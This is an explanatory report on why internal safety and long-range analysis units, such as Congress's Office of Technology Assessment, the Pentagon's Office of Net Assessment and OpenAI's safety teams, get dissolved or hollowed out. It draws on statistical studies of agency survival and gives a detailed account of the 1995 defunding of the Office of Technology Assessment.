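# Why internal safety and long-range analysis units get dissolved, and what makes them last

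## What are these units, and what does it mean to dissolve one?

The units in this report are small teams that governments and large companies set up to look far ahead, assess risks or warn of danger, rather than to run programmes or make products. How long they last varies widely. The Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank, ran for 52 years before a defence secretary closed it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a "superalignment" team in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and broke it up within a year. Four explanations for these endings recur: a new leader arrives, someone needs to cut the budget, the unit is suspected of disloyalty, or its legal basis was weak from the start.

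A unit answers to a principal, meaning a minister, a legislature, a chief executive or a board. Many units also rely on a patron, a senior person whose personal support keeps them funded and heard. The Office of Net Assessment had one in Donald Rumsfeld, who relied heavily on its founding director in the early 2000s. The office's influence often rose and fell with such relationships, according to a New York Times report carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025). A unit's constituency is the people outside it who would lose something if it closed, and would say so. Farmers and airlines are a constituency for a weather service, but an office that writes classified studies for the defence secretary has very few such people, perhaps only the think tanks that hold its research contracts.

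### What the units make, and for whom

The oldest kind is the government office for foresight or advice. Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get early notice of the benefits and harms of new technologies. Over two decades the office produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents for lawmakers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* describes an office that wrote for the defence secretary about threats and trends 20 to 30 years ahead. A related kind of office gives second opinions instead of forecasts. The armed services test their own weapons, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reviews their test plans and writes a separate assessment, which may disagree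 with theirs.

AI companies have safety teams. OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for assessing whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Such a team's findings matter most to the executives who decide whether to release a model.

The newest kind of unit is the government AI safety institute, which tests companies' models. The American one is part of the Commerce Department and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It used to publish reports on how safely particular systems performed. By August 2026 it had stopped, and Congress was asking why, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

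### Why the product is easy to cut

All of these units make judgements about things that have not happened yet. If a warning is right and somebody acts on it, the harm does not happen, so nobody can point to it. The drawbacks are immediate, because the organisation has to pay salaries and the principal is irritated to hear that a favoured weapon does not work or that a launch should wait.

The Independent set the stated saving from closing the Office of Net Assessment, more than $20 million a year, against a less tangible loss, preparation for future wars. By the Star-Advertiser's figures, $10 million to $20 million in a budget of $850 billion, the saving is at most about 0.002 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office, called it "budget dust" in a 2025 essay for the think tank CNAS, and argued that the office's often contrarian analysis proved its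 value decades later. Perhaps it did, but few defence secretaries stay in office long enough to see that value.

The benefit is hard to see, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a unit costs $20 million a year and guards against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. It pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 50,000. Now suppose it lowers that chance from 1% to 0.8%, which makes it worth about $2 billion a year, a hundred times its cost. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is still about 90% without the unit and 92% with it, so anyone looking back over the decade would most likely see no disaster either way.

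A useless unit can have the same clean record as an effective one, so a principal who suspects waste may be reasonable. In February 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley asked the Pentagon for information on the net assessments its Office of Net Assessment had produced since 2007, a request that an office responsible for such assessments should be able to answer easily. Invisible benefits make good units easy to cut and bad ones hard to identify, so a closure alone is poor evidence of whether the unit was useful.

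### The ways a unit ends

Dissolution is the end of a unit as a distinct body, whatever happens to its staff and work. In the United States, two of the routes to dissolution depend on the difference between authorisations and appropriations, which *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains. An authorisation is a law that creates or continues a body and defines what it may do. An appropriation is a law that lets the body spend money, usually for one year. Because appropriations run out even when the authorisation is permanent, a unit's supporters have to win the argument for funding every year, while its opponents need to win only once. Well over half of federal money goes to programmes funded directly by their authorising laws, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*, but these are mostly big entitlement programmes, not offices that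 write reports.

Repeal means that Congress withdraws a unit's authorisation, which is the most clear-cut way to end one. An example from outside safety and long-range analysis is the Pentagon's chief management officer, a senior post created in 2018 to cut costs. Congress abolished it through the 2021 defence authorisation act, with effect from 1 January that year.

Defunding a unit withholds its money but leaves the law that created it in place. Congress did this to the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 and never repealed the 1972 act. Saturno notes that a mere failure to appropriate enough money does not cancel an agency's statutory duties. The agency still cannot pay anyone to carry them out, and it generally may not use money that Congress appropriated for something else. Because the law that creates an office is separate from the law that funds it, a revival can also fail for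 lack of money. Members of the House introduced a bill in late October 2026 to rebuild the office under a new name, but Will (2026) points out in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that the bill does not specify any funding. If it passed as it stands, Congress would still have to provide the money.

(The reverse also happens. Congress can pay for something that no law has authorised. A House rule dating from 1837 forbids it, but a member has to object, the House can waive the rule, and once the money becomes law it carries its own authorisation. An executive order does not count as an authorisation under the House rule unless it derives from a statute.)

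An official can close a unit by order, without a vote. On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo that "disestablished" the Office of Net Assessment, reassigned its staff and cancelled its contracts. In the same memo, he asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office.

In a dispersal, a unit is dissolved and its staff and duties go to other teams. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI dispersed its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team.

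Hollowing out a unit means keeping its name but taking away its staff, access, resources or authority. The Pentagon's testing office is the clearest example. Congress requires the office to exist, as Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) notes, and Hegseth did not try to close it. In May 2025 he cut it from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, saying that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the change would save $300 million a year. The term "non-statutory" matters because an order can cut whatever the statute does not spell out, which for most offices is a great deal. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), ordered layoff notices within seven days for every civilian without one of the 30 remaining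 posts, put the office's senior leaders on leave immediately and ended its contractor support.

The extent of the damage is disputed. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the cut would "gut" the office. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), a former senior defence official said the cut was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests anyway, and that a change in testing standards would be more worrying. Later events seem to weaken this more optimistic view. By August 2026 the office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to Terrill (2026) in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Outsiders had relied on those reports to learn the office's second opinion.

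The last way to dissolve a unit is to give it a new name and a new mission. The US AI Safety Institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A new name can be harmless, so it matters what else changes. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Critics fear for the independence of the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

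Strictly, a hollow or renamed unit has not dissolved, because it still has staff and a budget. But leaving such units out of the count of dissolutions would make survival look much more common than it is.

### States and companies

A cabinet secretary can change a lot by memo, but some changes need Congress. Hegseth renamed an assistant secretary's post in November 2026 but could not make the change permanent without Congress, according to Roza's *The Pentagon brings back World War II-era OSS for special operations missions* (2026). A unit that is not established by its own law lacks that protection. CAISSI was in this position in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

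Companies usually face no such law. A chief executive can usually reorganise a team overnight without publishing a reason, although a board, charter or contract can limit this power. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president as its head of safety left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this change in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams.

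The evidence is also thinner for company closures than for government ones, and in some cases it may never improve. A government closure normally leaves an act, a memo or a senator's letter of protest, whereas a company closure may leave only a newspaper report based on unnamed staff and a spokesperson's reply.

### Did the unit end, or the work, or the power to stop something?

News reports tend to run these together, and the answers often differ.

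The Office of Technology Assessment closed, but some of its work continued elsewhere. Congress later told its audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office, to take up technology assessment, and that agency produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. The Office of Technology Assessment had only ever advised, so closing it took away no power to stop anything.

OpenAI's Preparedness team is harder to classify. The company and the Financial Times disagree about whether the unit ended, but agree that the work continues under senior staff in existing teams, who are each responsible for a subject such as biological or cyber risk. There is a case for this arrangement, because a central team's warnings can be filed and not acted on, and specialists who sit with the engineers may get more done. It is unclear, however, who has the power to stop a release. The Next Web argues that a named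 team used to decide when a model had become too dangerous, and that outsiders could hold it to that decision. OpenAI did slow its next model in early August, after the reported break-up, because of the model's hacking abilities, so someone there could still intervene, but the company has not said who.

It can even be unclear whether a unit has ended. Hegseth restored the Office of Net Assessment in October 2025 with a smaller budget, but in July 2026 the Pentagon's historians put "Net Assessment" under "Former and Disestablished Positions" in a list of officials (Department of Defense, 2026). Both can be true if the office came back without the director's old standing.

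The main cases are below. AGI Readiness was an OpenAI team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. None of the seven units ended through a repeal.

| Unit | Principal | Start | End | Manner of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | US Congress | 1972 | 1995 | Defunding |
| Office of Net Assessment | US defence secretary | 1973 | March 2025 | Closure by order; back in October 2025 with a smaller budget |
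| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | US defence secretary, with reports to Congress | 1983 | Still exists | Hollowing out since May 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | US commerce secretary; since 2026 also the White House, informally | 2023 | Still exists | Two changes of name, with signs of hollowing out |
| Superalignment team | OpenAI's leadership | 2023 | 2024 | Dispersal |
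| AGI Readiness team | OpenAI's leadership | By 2024 | 2024 | Dispersal |
| Preparedness team | OpenAI's leadership | 2023 | July 2026, which OpenAI disputes | Dispersal |

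## How often are government bodies abolished, and what predicts it?

The two best-known counts of how long American agencies last seem to contradict each other. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 bodies that existed inside US executive departments in 1923, only 27 had gone by 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 251 of the 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of the paper.

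### Turning a share into a yearly risk

Comparing the two counts requires converting each to a hazard rate, the chance that a body ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If that rate, h, is the same every year, the share of bodies surviving after t years is S(t) = exp(-ht), so h = -ln S(t) / t. Of Kaufman's 175 bodies, 148 survived 50 years, so S(50) is 0.846 and h is about 0.3% a year. At that rate, about half of the bodies would still exist after two centuries.

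Lewis's figures can't be converted to an annual rate in the same way, because Lewis's agencies started at different times, whereas Kaufman's bodies all had the same 50 years in which to end. About 41% of Lewis's agencies survived a 52-year period, but this doesn't imply a risk of 1.7% a year. If every agency faced a risk of 3.8% a year, an agency from 1947 would have an 85% chance of having ended by the end of 1997, and an agency from 1992 would have a 17% chance. The share that has ended therefore depends on when the agencies started as well as on their annual risk.

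The correct way to calculate the annual rate is to divide the number of endings by the total number of years in which agencies existed and could have ended. Lewis's data contain 251 endings over 6,550 such agency-years, or 3.8% a year, which is about eleven times Kaufman's rate. If that rate stayed constant, 15% of new agencies would reach age 50.

The same calculation is possible for two later studies. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed Lewis's data after removing temporary agencies and a few others that did not belong. *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2014) followed British public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers, from 1985 to 2008.

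| Study | Bodies | Endings | Years at risk | Endings per year at risk | Share lasting ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 | 27 | 50 for each survivor | 0.3% | 97% |
| Lewis | 426 | 251 | 6,550 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 | 227 | 6,299 | 3.6% | 70% |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 | 420 | 5,713 | 7.4% | 48% |

These rates are averages over bodies of all ages. Hamilton, West and colleagues found in *The mortality of companies* that the hazard was approximately constant at all ages among more than 25,000 listed North American companies. The evidence on age below shows that a constant hazard fits government agencies less well.

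### Why Kaufman and Lewis disagree

Most of the gap probably comes from Kaufman's sample. It included only bodies that existed in 1923, so it missed any that Congress or a president had already abolished, as well as any that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Lewis points out that people remember the old agencies that still exist and forget those that do not, such as the US Railroad Administration and the Grain Futures Administration.

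Starting from survivors would do no harm if every body faced the same constant risk, because the bodies alive in 1923 would then be no sturdier than new ones. But if some bodies are frail and tend to end early, a sample of survivors has already lost them. Kaufman's 0.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate for established bureaus in executive departments and a very poor one for something new. (Lewis also quotes Kaufman's overall total of 421 bodies, which makes 27 endings look like 6%. The extra 246 entered the data by being alive in 1973, so they could not have counted as dead.)

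Lewis also included independent agencies and some that belong to Congress, whereas Kaufman looked only inside executive departments. Earlier research had suggested that regulators inside departments face fewer difficulties than independent ones. Lewis's agencies were younger too, and officials had created more than half of them without a statute.

The rate also depends on what counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, but not if it only changed its name or moved whole to a new parent. By this rule the National Biological Service ended in the mid-1990s, although most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. An ending can even be a sign of success, as when the government closed four narcotics agencies to create the larger Drug Enforcement Administration. The same records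 would give a lower rate if an agency counted as surviving whenever its staff and work did.

Lewis would not count a simple change of name as an ending, but *Organizational Demography* describes an approach in which a new name alone can mark the end of an organisation's old form, citing the renaming of Dutch air traffic control in 1998. Under that approach, the US AI Safety Institute ended when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

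Greasley and Hanretty count mergers and splits as endings, which is one reason their 7.4% doesn't prove that British bodies are twice as fragile as American ones. But they worked from annual directories and treated a body that was missing from one edition and back in the next as a clerical error. A count like this could miss the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which was closed in March 2025 and restored that October. It would also count the Pentagon's testing office as surviving, even though the office lost most of its staff. Carpenter and Lewis chose not to track agencies that budget cuts had made ineffectual, because they considered such cases rare and often soon followed by a formal ending. That may be true of whole agencies, but it leaves the loss of staff or funding without abolition almost unstudied in these data.

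### New presidents, new parties and new ministers

Lewis used a Cox model, a regression that compares agencies ending at a given age with those still running at that age, to estimate how much each factor multiplies the hazard rate. The rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. It was also about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government where they could block its closure.

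An opposing president was in office in 46% of the agency-years. If nothing else differed, a 67% higher risk under opposing presidents would split the 3.8% average into roughly 2.9% a year under a friendly president and 4.9% under an opposing one. Over a four-year term, an opposing president would raise an agency's chance of ending from 11% to 18%, so most agencies would still survive.

An agency's risk of being abolished is highest when one party controlled everything at its creation and the other party controls everything now. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236%, which he gets by adding the separate effects. But effects in a Cox model multiply, and multiplying his coefficients gives a rate nearly five times that of an agency with no such change in control. A change of majority in the House had no clear effect without the other changes.

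Greasley and Hanretty found no party effect in Britain, though they had expected a large one. It should have been even stronger there, since a new government with a majority in Parliament faces few obstacles. They used budget speeches to place governments on a left-right scale, then measured how far each year's government was from the one that had set up the body. The distance made no difference to the risk of abolition, and the estimate is precise enough to make an effect larger than about 12% per standard deviation unlikely. They suggest that parties may hold back for fear of retaliation when they next lose office, or that public bodies adapt enough to each new government to be worth keeping. However, Britain changed its ruling party only once in the years studied, in 1997, so the result may depend heavily on that one handover.

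A change of minister may matter more than a change of party. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) studied British executive agencies, which deliver services such as licences and benefits, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to abolish agencies their predecessors had created, apparently to make their mark, especially when the agency attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. This suggests that good work may not protect a unit. A foresight office is also harder to defend on performance, because it usually has no results against targets to show a new minister.

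*The politics of government reorganization in Western Europe* (2023) links reorganisations in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain between 1980 and 2013 to shifts in cabinet ideology. These reorganisations were often changes of structure, so the study is stronger evidence that new governments restructure government bodies than that they abolish them.

### Do deficits kill agencies?

Carpenter and Lewis found that US federal agencies were more likely to be abolished when the federal budget was stronger, although politicians nearly always defend closures as a way to save money. A budget balance $102 billion higher in 1995 dollars, one standard deviation in their data, was associated with an abolition hazard rate about 50% higher. An agency that existed under constant large federal deficits would have been over 15 percentage points more likely to survive to age 50 than one that existed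 under constant surpluses.

Their explanation is that closing an agency costs money in the short run. The government has to pay severance, reassign the agency's duties, and often buy off its supporters with other spending. Most of the work continues because the law still requires it. When Republicans tried to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary cited an official study of an earlier proposal. The study estimated savings of just $3.5 million, from eliminating the secretary's own office.

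The link between budget surpluses and agency endings is uncertain, because surpluses might also pay for large new agencies that absorb old ones, as happened with narcotics enforcement. When Carpenter and Lewis added the number of new agencies created each year to the model, the budget effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant in the Cox version. Higher unemployment was associated with more endings, so agencies are not generally safer in hard economic times.

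The British evidence is even less clear. Greasley and Hanretty found that high public debt raised the risk of abolition for bodies in about their third to seventh years and lowered it for younger and older ones. Governments further to the right abolished more bodies at ordinary levels of debt, but left-wing governments reacted more strongly as debt rose. These findings don't support a simple rule that deficits lead to abolition, but they are compatible with politicians using cost as the public reason for closures they want anyway. James and colleagues also found that agencies less dependent on yearly appropriations had some protection from abolition.

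### The dangerous years

An older theory held that agencies are most vulnerable when they are new and grow safer as they gain allies. Another implied that the risk grows with age, because a new agency still has the coalition that created it and that coalition later breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis proposed that the risk starts low, rises to a peak and then falls.

In their model, a politician sets up an agency without knowing how often it will bungle its work or defy its instructions. These failures are rare and random, so the politician has little evidence at first, and each visible failure makes the politician more pessimistic. Closing the agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so the politician waits for more evidence and acts only when the expected losses are clearly above the cost of closure. Few agencies reach that point right away. The bad ones reach it after some years, leaving mostly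 agencies with low failure rates, some of which never reach it.

The data broadly fit this. The raw hazard rate peaked at about five years, and in the fitted models it peaked between five and twelve years. Carpenter and Lewis could reject a constant hazard. The evidence is stronger for the eventual fall in risk than for the early rise. In the model that assumed the least about the curve's shape, the difference between year one and year five was barely significant at the 10% level. The eventual fall helps explain why Kaufman's survivors looked almost immortal.

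A unit that exists to give warnings does not fit this model well. A principal who learns from visible events would see the unit's unwelcome reports at once but few of its successes, and so would learn mostly about its disobedience and very little about its competence.

### What a statute is worth

Kaufman found no difference in survival between bodies created by law and bodies created by executive action. In Lewis's larger and less selective sample, agencies created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. Carpenter and Lewis separated the kinds of executive action. Their estimates imply that the risk of ending is about 65% lower for an agency created by law than for one created by a president's executive order, and about 30% lower for one created by a department's own order.

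Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked at further devices that Congress uses to keep agencies out of a president's reach. The estimated chances of surviving 50 years were:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal budget review by the White House | About 60% | About 20% |
| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders | About 35% | About 25% |
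| Regulates an industry or activity | About 48% | About 25% |

Agencies created by statute were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to survive 15 years and 20 to 30 points more likely to survive 50. Agencies with a limit on how many leaders could come from one party were more than twice as likely to reach 50 years. The effect of fixed terms is hard to distinguish from chance. Some of the groups are also small, since only 39 agencies were exempt from normal budget review and 23 had the party rule.

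Part of the reason is that repealing a law is harder than signing an order. But fixed terms and party-balance requirements do little to make abolition harder, and Lewis argues that they protect an agency by keeping its policies close to what Congress wants. If so, they offer little protection from Congress itself. The Office of Technology Assessment was created by statute and was exempt from White House budget review, but it lasted only 23 years.

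Congress may give the best protection to the agencies it already cares about, in which case the protection is partly a sign of support and contributes less to their survival than it seems to. Lewis controlled for the agency's function and for political conditions when it began, and the effects remained. But Lewis could not measure the strength of each agency's constituency. Carpenter and Lewis also lacked this measure, and noted that tracking it would require thousands of observations. So the statistics cannot separate the effect of a good statute from the influence of the farmers, airlines or banks that lobbied for it.

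### From agencies to teams of ten or a hundred

These American studies mostly exclude safety and foresight units. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, research institutions, and offices too small to be listed in the government manual. He included the Office of Technology Assessment, but a ten-person team inside a department would not qualify.

The British data are a closer match, because advisory bodies account for 47% of the years observed, and these bodies rarely have their own budget and often have little staff. Greasley and Hanretty found that bodies with executive powers and departments run by a board or director instead of a minister had, as a group, 0.54 times the advisory bodies' risk of abolition. Given the overall rate of 7.4% a year, that implies a rate of roughly 9% for advisory bodies, so about four in ten would last a decade. Bodies set up to supply expertise had a somewhat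 lower risk than those set up to represent interest groups, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Regulators had a clearly lower risk, half that of the representative bodies.

Small size alone may not make an agency more likely to be abolished. Lewis found that agencies with a separate line in the federal budget, a crude measure of size, were not significantly more likely to survive, and *Why Perceived Size Matters for Agency Termination* (2016) notes that recent research finds only a very small effect of size on survival. It argues that people's beliefs about an agency's size matter more than its budget. But comparing large agencies with medium ones reveals little about a team whose members could all be reassigned within days.

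The effect of a new leader is the result most likely to apply to teams as well. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, in *Ministerial influence on the machinery of government*, studied changes inside Dutch ministries from 1980 to 2014, and these changes are much closer to the level of a team. They found that a change of minister and a shift in policy preferences between coalitions each affected a ministry's internal structure. A team also has more bosses above it than an agency does, and any of them can be replaced.

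The findings on budgets and age probably carry over less well, because in Carpenter and Lewis's account both depend on closure being expensive. A small team has few duties that the law requires someone else to take over, and its staff can often be reassigned without severance. The model therefore implies that a principal should need less evidence before closing it, and that the years of highest risk should come sooner. A deficit would do little to protect such a team. The advantage of a statute carries over only if the law names the team or its duties, and there is normally no such law for a company team.

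For a new advisory unit in government, an abolition rate of 4% a year looks like an optimistic guess and 9% a more realistic one. Some AI company teams lasted only about a year, which suggests a much higher rate, but that rate can't be estimated from the cases in this report because they were included largely because something happened to them. This selection bias is the reverse of Kaufman's. Estimating the rate would require a list of every such team that companies have set up, including those that never made the news.

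## Why did Congress stop funding its Office of Technology Assessment?

Agencies that Congress creates by statute tend to outlast those that officials create by order. The Office of Technology Assessment was created by statute and had a board of senior legislators and a good reputation, but Congress still closed it after 23 years. Much of the fight took place in open debate and recorded votes, so outsiders can compare the reasons people gave with what they did.

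### An office for both parties

Congress set up the office largely because it did not trust the executive branch. In the 1960s, members of Congress had to judge space, missile and energy programmes using evidence from the officials who wanted money for them. Charles Mosher, a Republican on the House science committee, complained in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that this rivalry between the branches did more to create the office than the environmental worries that first inspired the idea.

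The 1972 act put the office under a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives, each group split evenly between the two parties. The chair alternated between the House and Senate. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. Only committee chairs, the board, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study, so other members of Congress had to go through one of them.

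The office also avoided telling Congress what to do. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the office made recommendations only in its first assessment, and after that set out the options and their likely consequences.

Some of this caution came from the office's early political troubles. In the 1970s, board members placed their own aides on the staff. In 1977, colleagues from both parties accused Senator Edward Kennedy, then the board's chairman, of using the office for his own purposes, which he denied. According to *Science and Congress*, a history of the office published by The New Atlantis, the office's next director, Russell Peterson, ended the patronage after a senator threatened to halve the budget. Jack Gibbons, a physicist, then ran the office for 14 years, and its reputation improved.

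Congress gave the office $21.3 million for 1995, its last full year, then took back $650,000 during the year. The office had just under 200 staff. Its 1983 study of lie detectors helped persuade Congress to restrict employers' use of them. One supporter credited its review of new computers for the Social Security Administration with saving $368 million, about 17 times the office's yearly budget.

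### The House voted to keep it

In December 1994, a month after their party won control of both chambers, Republican senators voted to recommend closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Connie Mack, who had co-written the recommendation, became chairman of the Senate subcommittee that drafts Congress's own budget. OTA's final *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) records that party leaders chose to settle the matter through that budget. The committees responsible for the office's statute never had to decide whether to repeal it.

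Ron Packard, Mack's counterpart in the House, drafted a bill with no money for the office. The House Rules Committee allowed only amendments that left the bill's total unchanged, so anyone who wanted to save the office had to take the money from something else in the bill. Vic Fazio, a Democrat, and Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed taking it from the Library of Congress, the only item with an increase. They promised to restore the Library's money later. The Librarian apparently doubted that they could, and advised members to vote against the amendment.

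According to FYI's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House voted 228 to 201 on 21 June to replace Fazio's amendment with Houghton's, which cut the office's budget to $15 million and moved it into the Library's Congressional Research Service. The House then had to vote again to put the amended text into the bill. Such votes are normally a formality, but this one failed 213 to 214. Members told the office that the presiding officer had closed the vote while two supporters were running down the aisle to vote.

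After an uproar, the leadership agreed to hold the vote again the next day. Packard told members that the Speaker opposed the amendment, and that it would take $16.5 million from the Library and leave a quarter of its new holdings uncatalogued. The House passed it anyway, by 220 to 204, according to the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995). (The Congressional Research Service's later history of the office says that the amendment did not pass. That is true of the final law but not of the House.)

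Mack's Senate bill closed the office. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, and Ted Stevens, a Republican, proposed to save it by cutting Congress's other support agencies by 1%. The Library objected again, and the proposal failed in committee. Hollings then offered an amendment on the Senate floor, but a majority voted to table it, which killed it without a direct vote. Kennedy wrote afterwards that the supporters had come "a few votes short".

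A conference committee of members from both chambers then had to reconcile the two bills. Packard, whose own chamber had voted to keep the office, offered to accept the Senate's decision to close it. Fazio moved to fund the office without taking money from the Library, but the motion failed on a tie vote. After that, members could vote only for or against the whole bill.

The office closed on 29 September 1995. President Clinton vetoed the bill a few days later, but only because he thought Congress should not fund itself before finishing the rest of the budget. He signed an identical bill in November. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the bill's managers put the cost of the shutdown at $6,115,000, including severance pay. The Congressional Research Service lists only $3.6 million in new money for 1996. The other $2.5 million was probably left over from the year before, since Congress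 had reused the office's unspent funds before.

The House therefore voted to keep the office the last time it voted on it separately. Soon afterward, a few people, mainly the two subcommittee chairmen and the party leaders who backed them, were able to close it anyway.

### Did Congress need the money?

The office cost about $22 million, or 1.3% of the $1.7 billion bill. Fazio also pointed out that the bill was $26 million below its spending limit. Congress could have kept the office at its full budget and still had $4 million left. The office's supporters had to take money from the Library only because the Rules Committee required it.

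Blair thinks the Republican leaders wanted a symbol. They had campaigned on the Contract with America, a list of promises that included cutting Congress's own spending. Closing the office, which accounted for about 1% of the legislative budget, let them say they had eliminated an entire agency. They cut many more jobs at Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which lost 39% of its staff between 1992 and 1998. Those cuts didn't let them make the same claim, because the agency survived.

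The leadership's response to Houghton supports this view. His amendment would have cut the office's budget by about a third and abolished it as a separate agency, but the leaders still fought it. The amendment was a reasonable compromise if they mainly wanted savings, so they seem to have wanted to get rid of the office entirely.

The closure was disappointing as publicity. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the press tended to treat it as short-sighted or as the end of a congressional perk like free ice deliveries.

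Budget politics therefore gave the leaders a motive and a convenient procedure, but no shortage of money forced them to act. The symbolism also does not explain why they picked this agency, since they could have made an example of another small one.

### Was it slow, redundant or biased?

The office's reports usually took 18 months to two years. Robert Walker, the chairman of the House Science Committee, said the office had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". According to *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995), the office's last director, Roger Herdman, admitted that reports sometimes arrived after Congress had acted, but said that staff gave interim reports and testimony when asked. Former staff also argued that many of their subjects could wait. One of them, Julie Gorte, compared these to termites in the basement rather than a wolf at the door.

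Slowness was a fair criticism of the office but a weak reason to close it. Packard and Mack both suggested that Congress get advice from the National Academy of Sciences instead. Yet the National Academies, the group it belongs to, often took even longer. Herdman had also begun to reorganise the office to make it faster. In its final year the office produced a record 61 reports, though staff had to shorten some of them.

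Packard's main argument was that the office duplicated other agencies' work. He told the House that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could "do the same thing". Critics had said this since before the office existed, as Kunkle notes, and Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, said it again in 1979. The Senate Appropriations Committee supported the closure in 1995, but it weakened this argument by refusing to move the office's work to the Congressional Research Service. It considered the two bodies' purposes and methods "quite different" and thought a merger would substantially harm the research service.

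The most political explanation is that Republicans wanted revenge for the office's reports on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 background paper for the office, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote that the chance of a working shield was too remote to base national policy on. A fuller report in 1985 was more balanced but still discouraging, and a third in 1988 concluded that the system could destroy at best "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called this work "pernicious and distorted". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had accused the office of bias in a 1984 paper that also praised its quality controls.

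The missile reports do not explain the timing of the closure well. Republicans controlled the Senate when the first two came out, and the office survived. Its budget, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1992, four years after the third report. Curt Weldon, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, was among those who defended the office in 1995. His subcommittee had just added $800 million for missile defence, and he told the House that much of the case for the increase came from the office's studies. Blair, who worked at the office at the time, does not think the missile reports were the main cause of the closure.

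Suspicion of liberal bias probably made Republican leaders more willing to close the office, even if no single report decided the matter. According to The New Atlantis, many leading Republicans thought the office was too liberal but rarely said so publicly. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker in 1995, has described it as a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". The board's even split between the parties could not fully remove this suspicion, because Democrats had controlled the House, and therefore chaired its committees, from the office's creation until 1995.

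### The price of neutrality

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber explains the office's loss of funding without assuming that anyone disliked it. He argues that it became neutral because it answered to so many legislators. An adviser to a president can gain influence by helping one side, but an office that served committees led by rivals, under a board divided equally between the parties, would lose half its support if it took sides. Strict neutrality kept it from making many enemies, but it also meant that nobody depended on the office to win an argument, so few people had a strong reason to defend it.

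Gibbons put it more bluntly in 1995: "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one."

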